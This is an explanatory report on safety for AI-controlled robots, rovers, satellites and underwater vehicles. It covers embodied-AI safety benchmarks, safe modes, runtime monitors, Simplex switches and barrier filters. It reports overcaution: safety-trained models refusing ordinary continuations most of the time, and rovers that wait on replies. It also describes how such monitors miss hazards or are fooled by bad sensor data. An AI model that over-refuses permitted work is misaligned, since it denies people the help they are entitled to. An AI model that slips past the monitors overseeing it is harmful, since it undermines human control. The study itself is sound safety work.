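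*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this arrangement. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. This is closer to real use than a multiple-choice question because the model makes its decisions while directing a robot. However, the benchmark does not measure the quality of the robot's movements.

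Neither announcement gives scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers to a separate safety technical report for the results. The announcements show what the company considers worth testing, but not how often the model refuses correctly or asks for help it doesn't need.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 does better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. In a demonstration, it also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear. Such a demonstration has limited value without a failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

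In published tests of identifying when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, ER 2's answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If the kettle fills a 250-millilitre mug in five seconds, an error of that size means pouring 48 millilitres too much or too little. This would be a functional insufficiency, and the robot would need another way to detect a full mug, such as a scale.

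### Will better reasoning close the gap?

The results from ASIMOV-2.0 partly support the view that models already have most of the knowledge they need and would be safe if they had more time to reason before acting. All the models that Jindal and colleagues tested broke fewer of the rules about the robot's body when they had more time to reason. Small models gained the most, but GPT models didn't improve consistently between medium and high effort. Chang and colleagues' results also show that models have the knowledge, since ten of the twelve recognized more than 87% of the hazards when asked.

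The opposing view is that judging physical danger while acting is a separate skill that needs its own training. When Chang and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before each action, the rate of harm was 41.0%, compared with 39.5% without it. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings did lower the rate, from 37.4% to 30.4%. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* reports that GPT-5.4 held back less often at higher levels of reasoning. A model that reasons more may just produce a better justification for an arbitrary choice.

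Chang and colleagues set reasoning to low in every model that allows it, so higher settings might do better. But about half the harmful attempts contained no mention of the danger, and more reasoning about how to grip a microwave door will not help if the reasoning never covers the cat. The timing and subject of the reasoning probably matter more than its length. Developers could use the models' good answers by prompting them, before every irreversible action, to assess whether it would cause harm. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with a separate model as judge. The judge caught 77% of unsafe cases on average and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, but missed every hazard to property.

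Reasoning also can't make up for a wrong input. A model that receives a frozen image may reason correctly about a scene that no longer exists. Many vision-language-action models output only movements, so they have no written reasoning to extend. For these models, the options are different training or an outside check.

The evidence for training is stronger, though training has its own drawbacks. After Jindal and colleagues added 200 training examples about the limits of a robot's body, their model broke fewer rules than any of the leading models did with extended reasoning, and its own reasoning became half as long. In *HazardArena*, training on refusals nearly eliminated the harmful actions it covered. In *EmbodiSafety*, however, two small models became far too cautious after safety training. In image sequences where the right choice was to continue, both chose something else 71.9% of the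 time. Before training, the smaller one had done so 10.5% of the time.

### How far household tests apply in space and the deep sea

Many of the hazards in these tests involve children, pets or cookers, so they hardly arise for a Mars rover or an AUV four kilometres down. The household results apply fairly directly when people are nearby, such as when a crew lifts an AUV out of the water or Astrobee flies among astronauts.

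The tests are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they will fail in other settings. A stale camera image is just as misleading on the seabed, and the gap between recognizing a danger and avoiding it probably exists there too. Models may well be worse at recognizing dangers there. Hospitals provide hundreds of thousands of injury reports a year, and the internet has many warnings about medicine and children, but far less has been written about what a robot arm should avoid near a hydrothermal vent.

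Machines in these settings may also need smaller models that fit their on-board computers. In ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5 mini was 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. In LBJ-Bench, GPT-6 Luna refused far less often than GPT-6 Astra. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash, another fast model, refused slightly more often than Astra.

Space and deep-sea mission teams can list most of what their machine might damage, which is harder to do for a kitchen, where people move thousands of objects around all day. The teams can turn some semantic hazards into written rules, such as keeping a telescope a minimum angle from the Sun or keeping an AUV off mapped coral. A check that combines the trajectory with a map can enforce these rules, but they cover only hazards that somebody foresaw.

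Household tests also treat refusing and asking a person as safe outcomes, but on Mars or in the deep sea a reply may come late or not at all. The same overcaution that wastes a household robot owner's time could use up much of a rover's mission if the rover keeps waiting for replies.

Irreparable losses also change what counts as a good score. If a machine causes harm in a fraction $p$ of hazardous situations, the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ independent situations is

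$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

After refusal training, Chen and colleagues' real robot arm had a harm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the chance of causing harm at least once reaches 33% after 100 hazardous situations. Claude Fable 5.2's harm rate in LBJ-Bench was 26%, at which the chance reaches 95% after ten. Real missions would meet far fewer hazards per hour than a benchmark built from them, so these figures are not forecasts. But while the maker of a household robot can learn from one broken cooker and retrain every other robot, a team with a single vehicle may lose it the first time something goes wrong. Such a team would need to count near misses during testing. Chen and colleagues did this by recording how often a robot committed to a harmful action without completing it.

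## Safe states, and machines that cannot simply stop

A robot arm that has started a harmful action can often avoid the harm by stopping, because a stationary arm rarely endangers anyone, but a lander that shuts off its engine 100 metres above the Moon will crash. Engineers therefore plan for a safe state, a condition that a machine can enter and remain in at acceptable risk.

Each part of that definition matters. A satellite with stuck reaction wheels may be unable to enter a safe attitude. A drone can enter a hover but can't remain in one after its battery runs down. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. An AUV that sinks to the seabed may endanger nobody, but its owner still loses it.

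### Fail-safe, fail-soft and fail-operational

ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (ISO 20682, 2026) defines three ways a system can respond to a malfunction. A fail-safe system reverts to a state known to be within acceptable risk. A fail-soft system keeps part of its capability, and a fail-operational one continues to operate.

Suppose one of an AUV's six thrusters stops during a survey. A fail-operational vehicle finishes the survey with the other five. A fail-soft vehicle gives up the survey but can still return slowly to the ship. A fail-safe vehicle might shut down and float to the surface.

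The standard applies the same terms to the controller's sensors. If a reading disappears completely, the vehicle should abort the mission but may delay the abort to avoid a more severe failure, a response ISO classes as fail-soft. If a signal is only slightly disturbed, the vehicle can carry on (fail-operational). If the errors grow until they interfere with the mission, the fail-safe response applies.

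All three definitions start from a malfunction, so they don't cover a learned policy that steers badly only because its training didn't include soft mud. Limits on the vehicle's condition are more useful here because they apply whatever the cause. The AUV in *Morpheus* (2022) has a mission manager that enforces limits the operator sets before launch, including a maximum depth, a minimum battery voltage and a maximum internal pressure. If the vehicle breaks a limit, the manager switches it to a safe mode chosen for that limit. The manager also gives the autonomy software control only for a set period, then ends the mission.

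### Cutting the power to seven machines

If someone cuts the power to all of a machine's actuators but leaves its computer and radio running, the result depends almost entirely on what holds the machine up.

| Machine | What happens | How long it is safe | Who or what is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted-down arm | Brakes lock the joints | Indefinitely | Anyone the arm has already pinned |
| Arm holding a load | The gripper holds on or lets go | Indefinitely, or not at all | People nearby, the load |
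| Walking robot | It falls over | Unsafe during the fall, usually safe afterwards | People beside it, the robot |
| Satellite in a stable orbit | It stays in orbit but may start to turn | Hours to years | The satellite, and eventually others |
| Lander in descent | It falls | Not at all, until just above the ground | The lander and any crew |
| AUV in open water | It floats up, if it is buoyant | Hours to days at the surface | The vehicle, small boats |
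| AUV under an ice shelf | It floats up against the ice | Indefinitely for people, not at all for the owner | The vehicle and its data |

Most industrial arms have brakes that are closed by springs and held open by electricity, so a power cut locks the joints. But a vacuum gripper loses its hold when the pump stops, and a load that falls 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 metres a second. Spring-closed jaws keep their grip, but holding on can also be dangerous. If the arm is pouring boiling water when the brakes lock, the kettle stays tilted and keeps pouring until the water level drops below the spout.

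A walking robot must constantly correct its balance to stay upright. When a 60-kilogram humanoid falls, its centre of mass may drop 80 centimetres, which releases as much energy as a 24-kilogram sack falling two metres. The robot is usually safe once it is on the floor, unless it is at the top of a staircase and could fall further.

A satellite can stay in orbit without power, at least for a while. But if its reaction wheels lose power, friction slows them and their spin passes to the satellite's body, which may turn the solar panels away from the Sun. The InnoCube satellite can safely tumble while idle, but a satellite with panels on only one side might drain its battery within hours. A satellite without thrusters also can't avoid debris.

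A lander has the least time. If its engine stops 100 metres above the Moon while it is descending at 10 metres a second, it hits the ground 6.5 seconds later at about 21 metres a second. If the engine stopped while the lander was hovering one metre up, it would land at 1.8 metres a second, an impact its legs could probably absorb.

### Stop categories for industrial machines

Factory engineers have a standard vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, lists three stop categories:

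- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators immediately.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the machine ends up without power.

Category 0 suits the bolted-down arm, and it works for a while on the satellite and on a buoyant AUV in open water. For an arm holding a load, category 1 is often better because it gives the arm time to put the load down, or category 2 if the gripper needs power to hold on. Category 1 also suits a walking robot that can crouch or lie down before it loses power.

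The stop categories come from factories, where a person can walk over to a stopped machine and fix it. None of them suits a lander in mid-descent, because the only controlled stop it can make is landing. An autonomous underwater vehicle under ice could make a category 2 stop by hovering with its power on, but only until its battery ran out.

Category 1 and 2 stops also need a working controller while the machine halts. If a learned policy caused the emergency, a different controller should bring the machine to rest.

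### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft have their own version of a controlled stop, called safe mode. The software enters it when it detects a serious problem, such as a low battery, a loss of attitude control or a computer restart. The usual sequence is:

1. Stop the planned activities and switch off instruments that the spacecraft doesn't need to survive.
2. Find the Sun with simple sensors and turn the solar panels towards it.
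3. Point an antenna at Earth, or switch to one with a beam wide enough not to need precise pointing.
4. Send basic telemetry and wait for commands.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before its scheduled Pluto flyby, NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode after its main computer became overloaded. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team had the probe operating normally again by 7 July. It lost some observations but was never in much danger, because it was coasting through empty space and its nuclear power source did not need sunlight.

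Most spacecraft depend on solar panels, so the battery has to last until the panels face the Sun. Turning them requires a working sensor and a working actuator, so safe mode cannot cut power to all actuators. The radio also has to work, and somebody on Earth has to be listening.

The loss of contact with SOHO, a European-American solar observatory, in June 1998 shows how these requirements depend on one another. Its Sun-seeking safe mode used a gyroscope to control roll, but a command sequence had left that gyroscope switched off. The operators saw that two gyroscopes gave different readings and switched off the one that was working. The spacecraft spun faster, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and it soon had no power for its radio. Engineers picked up a signal again in August and had SOHO pointing at the Sun by mid-September. They had time because there was nothing nearby for the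 spacecraft to hit.

Safe mode would be the wrong response during a landing or the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet. Engineers usually disable or restrict it at these times and design the spacecraft to be fail-operational, with a second computer ready to continue the manoeuvre.

Waiting for commands also works only if someone sends them. AstroForge plans to send none to Autonomy-1, so the spacecraft would need a way to diagnose the problem and leave safe mode by itself.

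### How an AUV aborts

In the open ocean, an AUV usually aborts a mission by going up. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a typical abort, in which the vehicle drops a weight and tries to surface. The triggers include a leak, a stuck propeller, and going too deep or too close to the seabed. Some vehicles can also gain buoyancy from compressed gas, although valves can fail and gas can leak (Chen, Niu and colleagues, *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, 2025).

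Dropping a weight is attractive because it needs so little to work. If an electromagnet holds the weight, even a dead battery releases it. A five-kilogram lead weight pulls down with a net force of about 45 newtons in seawater, so dropping it from a vehicle that neither sinks nor floats gives the same force upwards. The vehicle speeds up until drag balances that force:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{\rho C A}}$$

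Here $F$ is the upward force, $\rho$ is the density of seawater, $C$ is the drag coefficient and $A$ is the area facing the flow. With a drag coefficient of 1, a vehicle two metres long and 20 centimetres wide rises on its side at 47 centimetres a second. It would take about 70 minutes to surface from 2,000 metres, and could then send its position by satellite.

The surface is not completely safe, because waves, fog and ships can make recovery harder. The vehicle can instead sink to the seabed where the seabed is shallower than its crush depth. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) note in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* that the vehicle can also send its position from the seabed.

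#### What ice changes

If the vehicle is under ice, dropping the same weight makes it float up against the underside, where satellite signals can't reach it and the support ship may not be able to either.

A vehicle lost under sea ice at least has some chance of rescue. Lu's *Voyage to Antarctica* describes the search for AUV 9, which lost contact with its ship during a trial under a floe. The ship cut into ice 6 to 10 metres thick until the crew found the AUV's signal again. They then sent down a remotely operated vehicle to retrieve it.

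Brito and colleagues put the chance of recovering an AUV stranded under an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, at "almost zero". The shelf is typically about 180 metres thick even at its seaward edge. A cabled vehicle might reach an AUV stranded within a few hundred metres of that edge. Farther in, a team would have to know the AUV's exact position and drill through the ice with hot water.

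To estimate the risk to the AUV Autosub3, Brito and colleagues asked ten experts how likely each of 63 past faults was to cause its loss in different settings. In one fault, the vehicle left its holding pattern near the ship and headed the wrong way. A designer of control systems rated the chance of loss at 0.5% in open water and 90% under an ice shelf. For the same fault under sea ice, that designer and one colleague put the chance of loss at 70%, while everyone else put it below 15%. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but a vehicle heading the wrong way clearly has fewer ways out under an ice shelf than in open water.

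The study also reports that Autosub3's owner accepted an estimated 10% to 23% chance of losing the uncrewed vehicle in a planned Antarctic campaign, depending on the missions and the sea ice. The estimates assumed that before each mission the team would check for faults by running the vehicle for tens of kilometres where they could still recover it.

Its predecessor, Autosub2, had become trapped under Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005, on its second mission there. When the ship returned to listen, the emergency beacon was sounding every minute instead of every ten, which indicated an abort, but a power failure could also have set it off. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, found that an abort command and a power failure were equally likely causes of the vehicle's loss.

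If an abort command was the cause, the vehicle's safety response trapped it. The beacon gave the team the vehicle's precise position, but the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* says they had no chance of recovering it.

An AUV under ice therefore needs an abort that takes it back to open water. That requires propulsion, navigation and enough battery power for the return, and the fault that triggers the abort may already have removed one of these. The way back can also change. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how Autosub2 was returning from a 144-kilometre mission under Arctic ice in August 2004 when it found a deep ridge of ice blocking its route. The ridge had drifted there, so a route fixed in advance could not have allowed for it.

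### The loss of Ran

Ran was a seven-metre AUV that the University of Gothenburg used from 2018. In 2019 it became the first vehicle to take measurements under Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. In 2022 it spent 27 days surveying the underside of the nearby Dotson Ice Shelf, covering more than 1,000 kilometres and going as far as 17 kilometres in. The university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that Ran carried out more than 40 missions under ice, some lasting over 24 hours without communication.

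According to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the team started Ran near the seabed and outside the ice, then gradually moved it to harder dives close to the ice's underside. People programmed each route in advance, and the vehicle's navigation system brought it back to open water.

Ran returned to Dotson in January 2024 and completed one repeat dive. On the last planned dive of the expedition, it did not appear at the rendezvous point. The icebreaker Araon broke off its journey home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, but found nothing. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February and reports that Ran is very likely still deep under the ice shelf.

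Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspects that Ran got into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. The vehicle could have hit the ice, lost power or made a navigation error, but nobody can tell what happened without the wreck or its logs.

There is no known evidence that a learned model caused the loss. Ran was following a programmed route, and neither the university nor the Thwaites collaboration mentions a learned controller. The case is relevant because the setting made recovery harder. In open water, many of the same faults would have left Ran floating on the surface and sending its position.

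A missed rendezvous does not always mean a lost vehicle. In February 2022, the British AUV Boaty McBoatface failed to return on time from a mission 20 kilometres under the same ice shelf. Ling (2022) recounts in *Boaty* that its team tried to contact it 21 times over ten hours. They searched again after its mission time-out, when it was supposed to abort and surface, and still found nothing. Almost two days after it was due, the vehicle began sending satellite messages from open water. Until then, the people on the ship could not tell whether it was lost or only late.

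Ran's long record, like the two Mars drives, was weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A vehicle with a 7% chance of being lost on each mission would still complete 40 missions in a row about 5% of the time.

### Does reliability underwater depend on autonomy?

One response to losses like these is to give the vehicle more ability to rescue itself. REMARO, an EU-funded project on AI for marine robots, reached this conclusion. In CORDIS's *Risk-aware AI makes underwater robots more reliable*, its coordinator, Andrzej Wasowski, argues that underwater robots' "reliability relies on autonomy". The argument runs roughly as follows:

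1. Unexpected things happen to underwater vehicles, and people can't foresee all of them.
2. Nobody can monitor or control the vehicle when they happen.
3. So only the vehicle can recover from them.
4. So a vehicle that can't make its own decisions can't be reliable.

REMARO also developed a planner that avoids risky routes. Suppose an AUV has 12 hours of power left and can take either of two routes home. The first usually takes 7 hours but takes 14 in one case out of 20, and the second always takes 10. The first route averages 7.35 hours, but using it would lose the vehicle 5% of the time. A planner that minimizes average time would pick the first route, while REMARO's planner favours the second.

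The companies that worked with REMARO raised the main objection. Their equipment is expensive and safety-critical, and they found it unacceptable that AI algorithms can behave unpredictably in rare conditions. Wasowski agrees that current AI methods are not predictable enough for them. This is a serious problem for his argument because emergencies are rare, so a learned policy would have to work best in the situations where it has the least training data.

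The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because hand-written software could compare the routes home, and such software already makes most of the urgent decisions on Mars. The companies' objection applies only if the vehicle needs a learned model to recognize the emergency or respond to it.

Hardware failures are a bigger problem for the argument. Wasowski says reliability here is mostly about recovering from the unexpected rather than building more robust actuators. But Strutt judged that the fault in Autosub2 most likely came from manufacturing or assembly (52%) or maintenance (25%), and Chen, Niu and colleagues cite studies that attribute more than half of AUV losses to power failures. Software can't bring home a vehicle that has no power, so for such losses, better connectors and a second battery would help more than software that makes better decisions.

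#### What evidence would decide

A learned recovery system is worth having if it saves more vehicles in emergencies than it loses on normal missions. Let $q$ be the share of missions that have an emergency. Let $r_L$ and $r_H$ be the chances of getting home from one with learned and hand-written recovery, and let $f$ be the added chance that the learned system loses the vehicle on a normal mission. The learned system is better if

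$$q\,(r_L - r_H) > (1 - q)\,f$$

If 5% of missions have an emergency and learning raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%, it saves one vehicle per 100 missions. Learning is then worthwhile only if it causes fewer than about one loss per 95 normal missions. To show with 95% confidence that this loss rate, $f$, is below 1%, a team would need about 300 normal missions without a loss caused by the learned system. Ran made a little over 40 missions under ice in six years, so most of this evidence would have to come from simulation and from safer water.

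*SUAVE* (2023) provides a test bed for part of the comparison. Its AUV must find, follow and inspect a pipeline on the seabed while thrusters fail and visibility changes. The software can respond by recovering the thrusters or changing the vehicle's height above the bottom. Researchers could run learned and hand-written recovery on the same failures and count how often each succeeds. *SUAVE*'s two kinds of disturbance are known in advance, so to address the companies' objection, researchers would also have to add failures that neither system's developers had seen.

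Trials at sea could use an imaginary ice shelf. The team would program a ceiling at a depth of, say, 50 metres, switch off a thruster or falsify a sonar reading, and require the vehicle to reach the edge of the ice before surfacing. If the vehicle failed, a separate timer would release a weight so that the vehicle floated up, and the team could recover it and use its logs to find out why.

Ran's replacement, Ran II, could eventually provide evidence from real ice. The University of Gothenburg expects to receive it this winter. It will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, which does not specify whether any of that support will come from a learned model.

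## Limits and backup controllers that act during operation

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and can override the main controller at any moment. It can therefore react to a wall 20 metres ahead of an autonomous underwater vehicle, which a timer that drops the vehicle's ballast weight can't do. Runtime assurance is attractive for learned models because nobody has to verify the network itself.

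*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an early rescue by such a system. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have done the same if a faulty autopilot had caused the dive.

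### The Simplex design

Crenshaw (2008) traces the design behind many of these systems to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers call the design Simplex, and it has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody has been able to verify
- a monitor, which receives the machine's state and the untrusted controller's next command
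- a switching rule, which determines whether that command goes to the actuators
- a backup controller, which is simpler and better understood, and takes over when the rule rejects the command.

Sha (2008) explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. They set a timer and check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

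There is usually no such check for a thruster command, because no single command is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check whether the command would leave the machine in a state the backup controller could still handle. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex flight software is backed up by a second controller based on control laws from the 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years, and the 777's normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions they can handle.

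*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the untrusted controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the actuators. $C_S$ is the safe set, the states from which the machine can stay within its limits indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states that are currently within those limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time.

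Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but for complex machines they usually have to use a region much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes more than it needs to. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup controller at every step and check that it would bring the machine to a safe state or path that the machine can maintain. For example, a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft near another can coast around it on a closed ellipse with its thrusters off. Simulation adapts to changing surroundings more easily than a precomputed set, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

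The rule must also specify when the untrusted controller regains control. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a stated condition is met, such as an operator's approval. An unlatched system switches back as soon as the machine is in the safe set again. This interrupts the task less but may immediately return control to the policy that caused the problem.

### Changing a command as little as possible

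A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, while a filter is designed to make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. If a policy steers an AUV slightly too close to a rock, a filter can turn the vehicle a few degrees without changing its speed.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that the computer calculates from the machine's state. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, give the usual definition. The state is safe when $h \geq 0$, and from every safe state there has to be an available command that keeps the rate of change of $h$ above a certain value. In the simplest version, the filter solves

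$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

#### An AUV approaching a wall

Suppose an AUV is heading straight for a wall at distance $d$ and speed $v$, and can brake at up to $a$. It needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so a natural choice is

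$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is the distance that would be left over after full braking. With $d$ = 20 metres, $v$ = 1.5 metres a second and $a$ = 0.1 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 11.25 metres and $h$ is 8.75 metres.

If the vehicle brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot{h} = -v + vb/a$. Putting this into the filter's condition gives the least braking it will accept:

$$b \geq a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

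With $\alpha$ = 0.1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 0.042 metres per second squared. It changes nothing if the policy is already braking harder than that, and adds just enough braking to reach the minimum if the policy is coasting.

| Distance to the wall at 1.5 m/s | $h$ | Braking from the filter | Braking from a Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 18.75 m | None | None |
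| 20 m | 8.75 m | 0.042 m/s² | None |
| 15 m | 3.75 m | 0.075 m/s² | None |
| 11.25 m | 0 m | 0.1 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |

The filter starts to brake gently about 26 metres from the wall, while the switch does nothing until the last possible moment and then brakes fully. A real switch would act a little earlier to leave a margin. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes the filter behave more like the switch and delays braking until the wall is 14 metres away.

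All of this depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the sonar overestimates every distance by 10 metres, so that the wall is actually 10 metres away. The true $h$ is then −1.25 metres, and even with full braking the vehicle would hit the wall at 0.5 metres a second. But the monitor calculates $h$ as 8.75 metres and commands gentle braking. If the policy adds no braking of its own, the vehicle hits the wall about eight seconds later at 1.1 metres a second, while the monitor still shows a margin of four metres.

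#### Several limits at once

A filter can enforce several limits together, which is useful when one spacecraft inspects another. Dunlap and colleagues used six, including a stopping-distance rule like the AUV's and a speed rule that makes the inspector slow down as it gets closer. When the two spacecraft are 50 metres apart, centre to centre, the stopping-distance rule alone would let the inspector approach at 2.5 metres a second. The speed rule allows only 0.3 metres a second, which leaves much more room for error.

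The team tested a learned controller with this filter on drones that flew inside a cage and imitated the motion of spacecraft. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drones' positions, so the test shows that the method can work when the position is known accurately. A spacecraft would have to estimate its distance from the other spacecraft with its own sensors.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions that filters can cause chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth, and presents Simplex as a better choice for machines with little computing power. That limit matters for a satellite with a processor as small as InnoCube's.

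### InnoCube's safety cage

InnoCube, the satellite that tested the learned attitude controller LeLaR, used a simple switch. Its safety cage follows a design from the machine-learning handbook of the European space standards body ECSS. According to Djebko and colleagues, the limits for the main experiments were:

- 1,500 revolutions a minute for two of the reaction wheels and 700 for the wheel that controls roll
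- a change in wheel speed of 100 revolutions a minute per second
- a rotation of 20 degrees a second about any axis of the satellite
- 15 minutes per experiment.

The team chose the limits after listing the ways a bad controller could harm the satellite. Fast rotation puts stress on the flexible antenna rods, weakens the radio link and makes the solar panels less effective. The most likely cause of fast rotation is spin passing from the wheels to the satellite's body.

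The wheel speed limits therefore cap how fast the satellite can rotate, whatever the controller commands. Based on the published inertias, a wheel at 1,500 revolutions a minute can turn the satellite at about 12 degrees a second. The roll wheel is limited to 700 revolutions a minute because the satellite is easier to turn about its long axis, but it can still produce about 24 degrees a second. Keeping roll below 20 degrees a second requires the separate limit on rotation.

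The monitor runs in parallel with the control loop and checks the satellite's telemetry against these rules. If the satellite exceeds a monitored limit, the monitor disables the controller and no further commands go to the actuators. After a set time, the wheels switch off to save power. An operator has to reset the system before another experiment can begin.

Idling is a good backup for InnoCube because the satellite can tumble without running short of power. It requires no working wheel, attitude estimate or quick reply from Earth. The main risk is in the switch to idling. Djebko and colleagues note that turning off the wheels without first slowing them in a controlled way can make the satellite spin fast. The cap on wheel speed also limits this spin.

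But the cage does not check where the satellite points, so a controller that turned InnoCube slowly and smoothly to the wrong attitude would stay within every limit.

### AFRL's flight in shadow mode

The US Air Force's research laboratory announced in July 2026 that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation without human intervention, within a single orbit (AFRL, 2026). The team had trained the network by reinforcement learning and then uploaded it to the satellite.

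The flight also carried two kinds of monitor. "Watchdogs" detect when the network approaches situations that nobody has verified, so that a backup can take over. "Guardrails" check the satellite's state and the network's output, and intervene near preset limits. The distinction is useful because a network can enter an unfamiliar situation well before the satellite is in danger, or steer the satellite towards danger in a familiar one.

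Both ran only in shadow mode, where they processed live data but could not act. AFRL introduces them with the words "to ensure mission safety", but they could not make that flight safer. Shadow mode can reveal false alarms and missed warnings. If a guardrail would have intervened 40 times during a turn that went well, its limits are probably too tight.

Shadow mode can't show what happens after a monitor overrides a command, because the override would change the satellite's path and the network's later inputs, and the backup controller would have to work from there. AFRL's statement doesn't include how often the monitors would have acted, so the flight is evidence that the network could steer the satellite, but not that the monitors could have kept it safe.

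### Filters for vision-language-action models

A robot arm reaching past a glass has no safe fallback comparable to a spacecraft idling in orbit, so most filters for vision-language-action models steer the arm around obstacles. These filters don't require retraining the model or depend on its internal workings.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes a typical example:

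1. A vision-language model names the object that the arm should avoid.
2. A detector finds it in the camera images, and depth measurements give its position and size.
3. The software encloses the object in an ellipsoid, and places five more around the gripper, wrist and forearm.
4. For each command from the policy π0.5, a control barrier function calculates the smallest change that keeps the ellipsoids apart.
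5. The software follows the object's motion in the images and moves its ellipsoid accordingly, about four times a second.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses depth sensors to map all occupied space and protects the whole arm, along with anything it is holding. In simulation, the arm avoided collisions in 91.2% of attempts when the held object was protected and 76.7% when it was not.

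Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a filter on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. They made 20 attempts per condition, each with an obstacle on the direct path. The table shows the results for π0.5 in all three studies, first without the filter and then with it.

| Test | Collisions | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
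|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation with moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation with clutter | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, sponge | 100% → 0% | 30% → 5% | 0% → 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, drawer | 100% → 0% | 45% → 5% | 0% → 5% |

The filters clearly reduce collisions, but the rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and counted collisions differently. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the hazard moved more than a millimetre. If only recorded contact between robot and hazard counts, the rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a real arm, Agarwal's filter reduced attempts in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

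Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped, and the collision rate was 22.4%. Supplying the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced the rate only to 18.4%. The software approximates how the arm's links will move, and the elbow and upper arm have no protection. If the filter finds no command that satisfies all its limits, the arm carries out the policy's original action, so the protection can disappear just when the arm has the least room to move. A Simplex backup that held the arm still would be a sensible addition.

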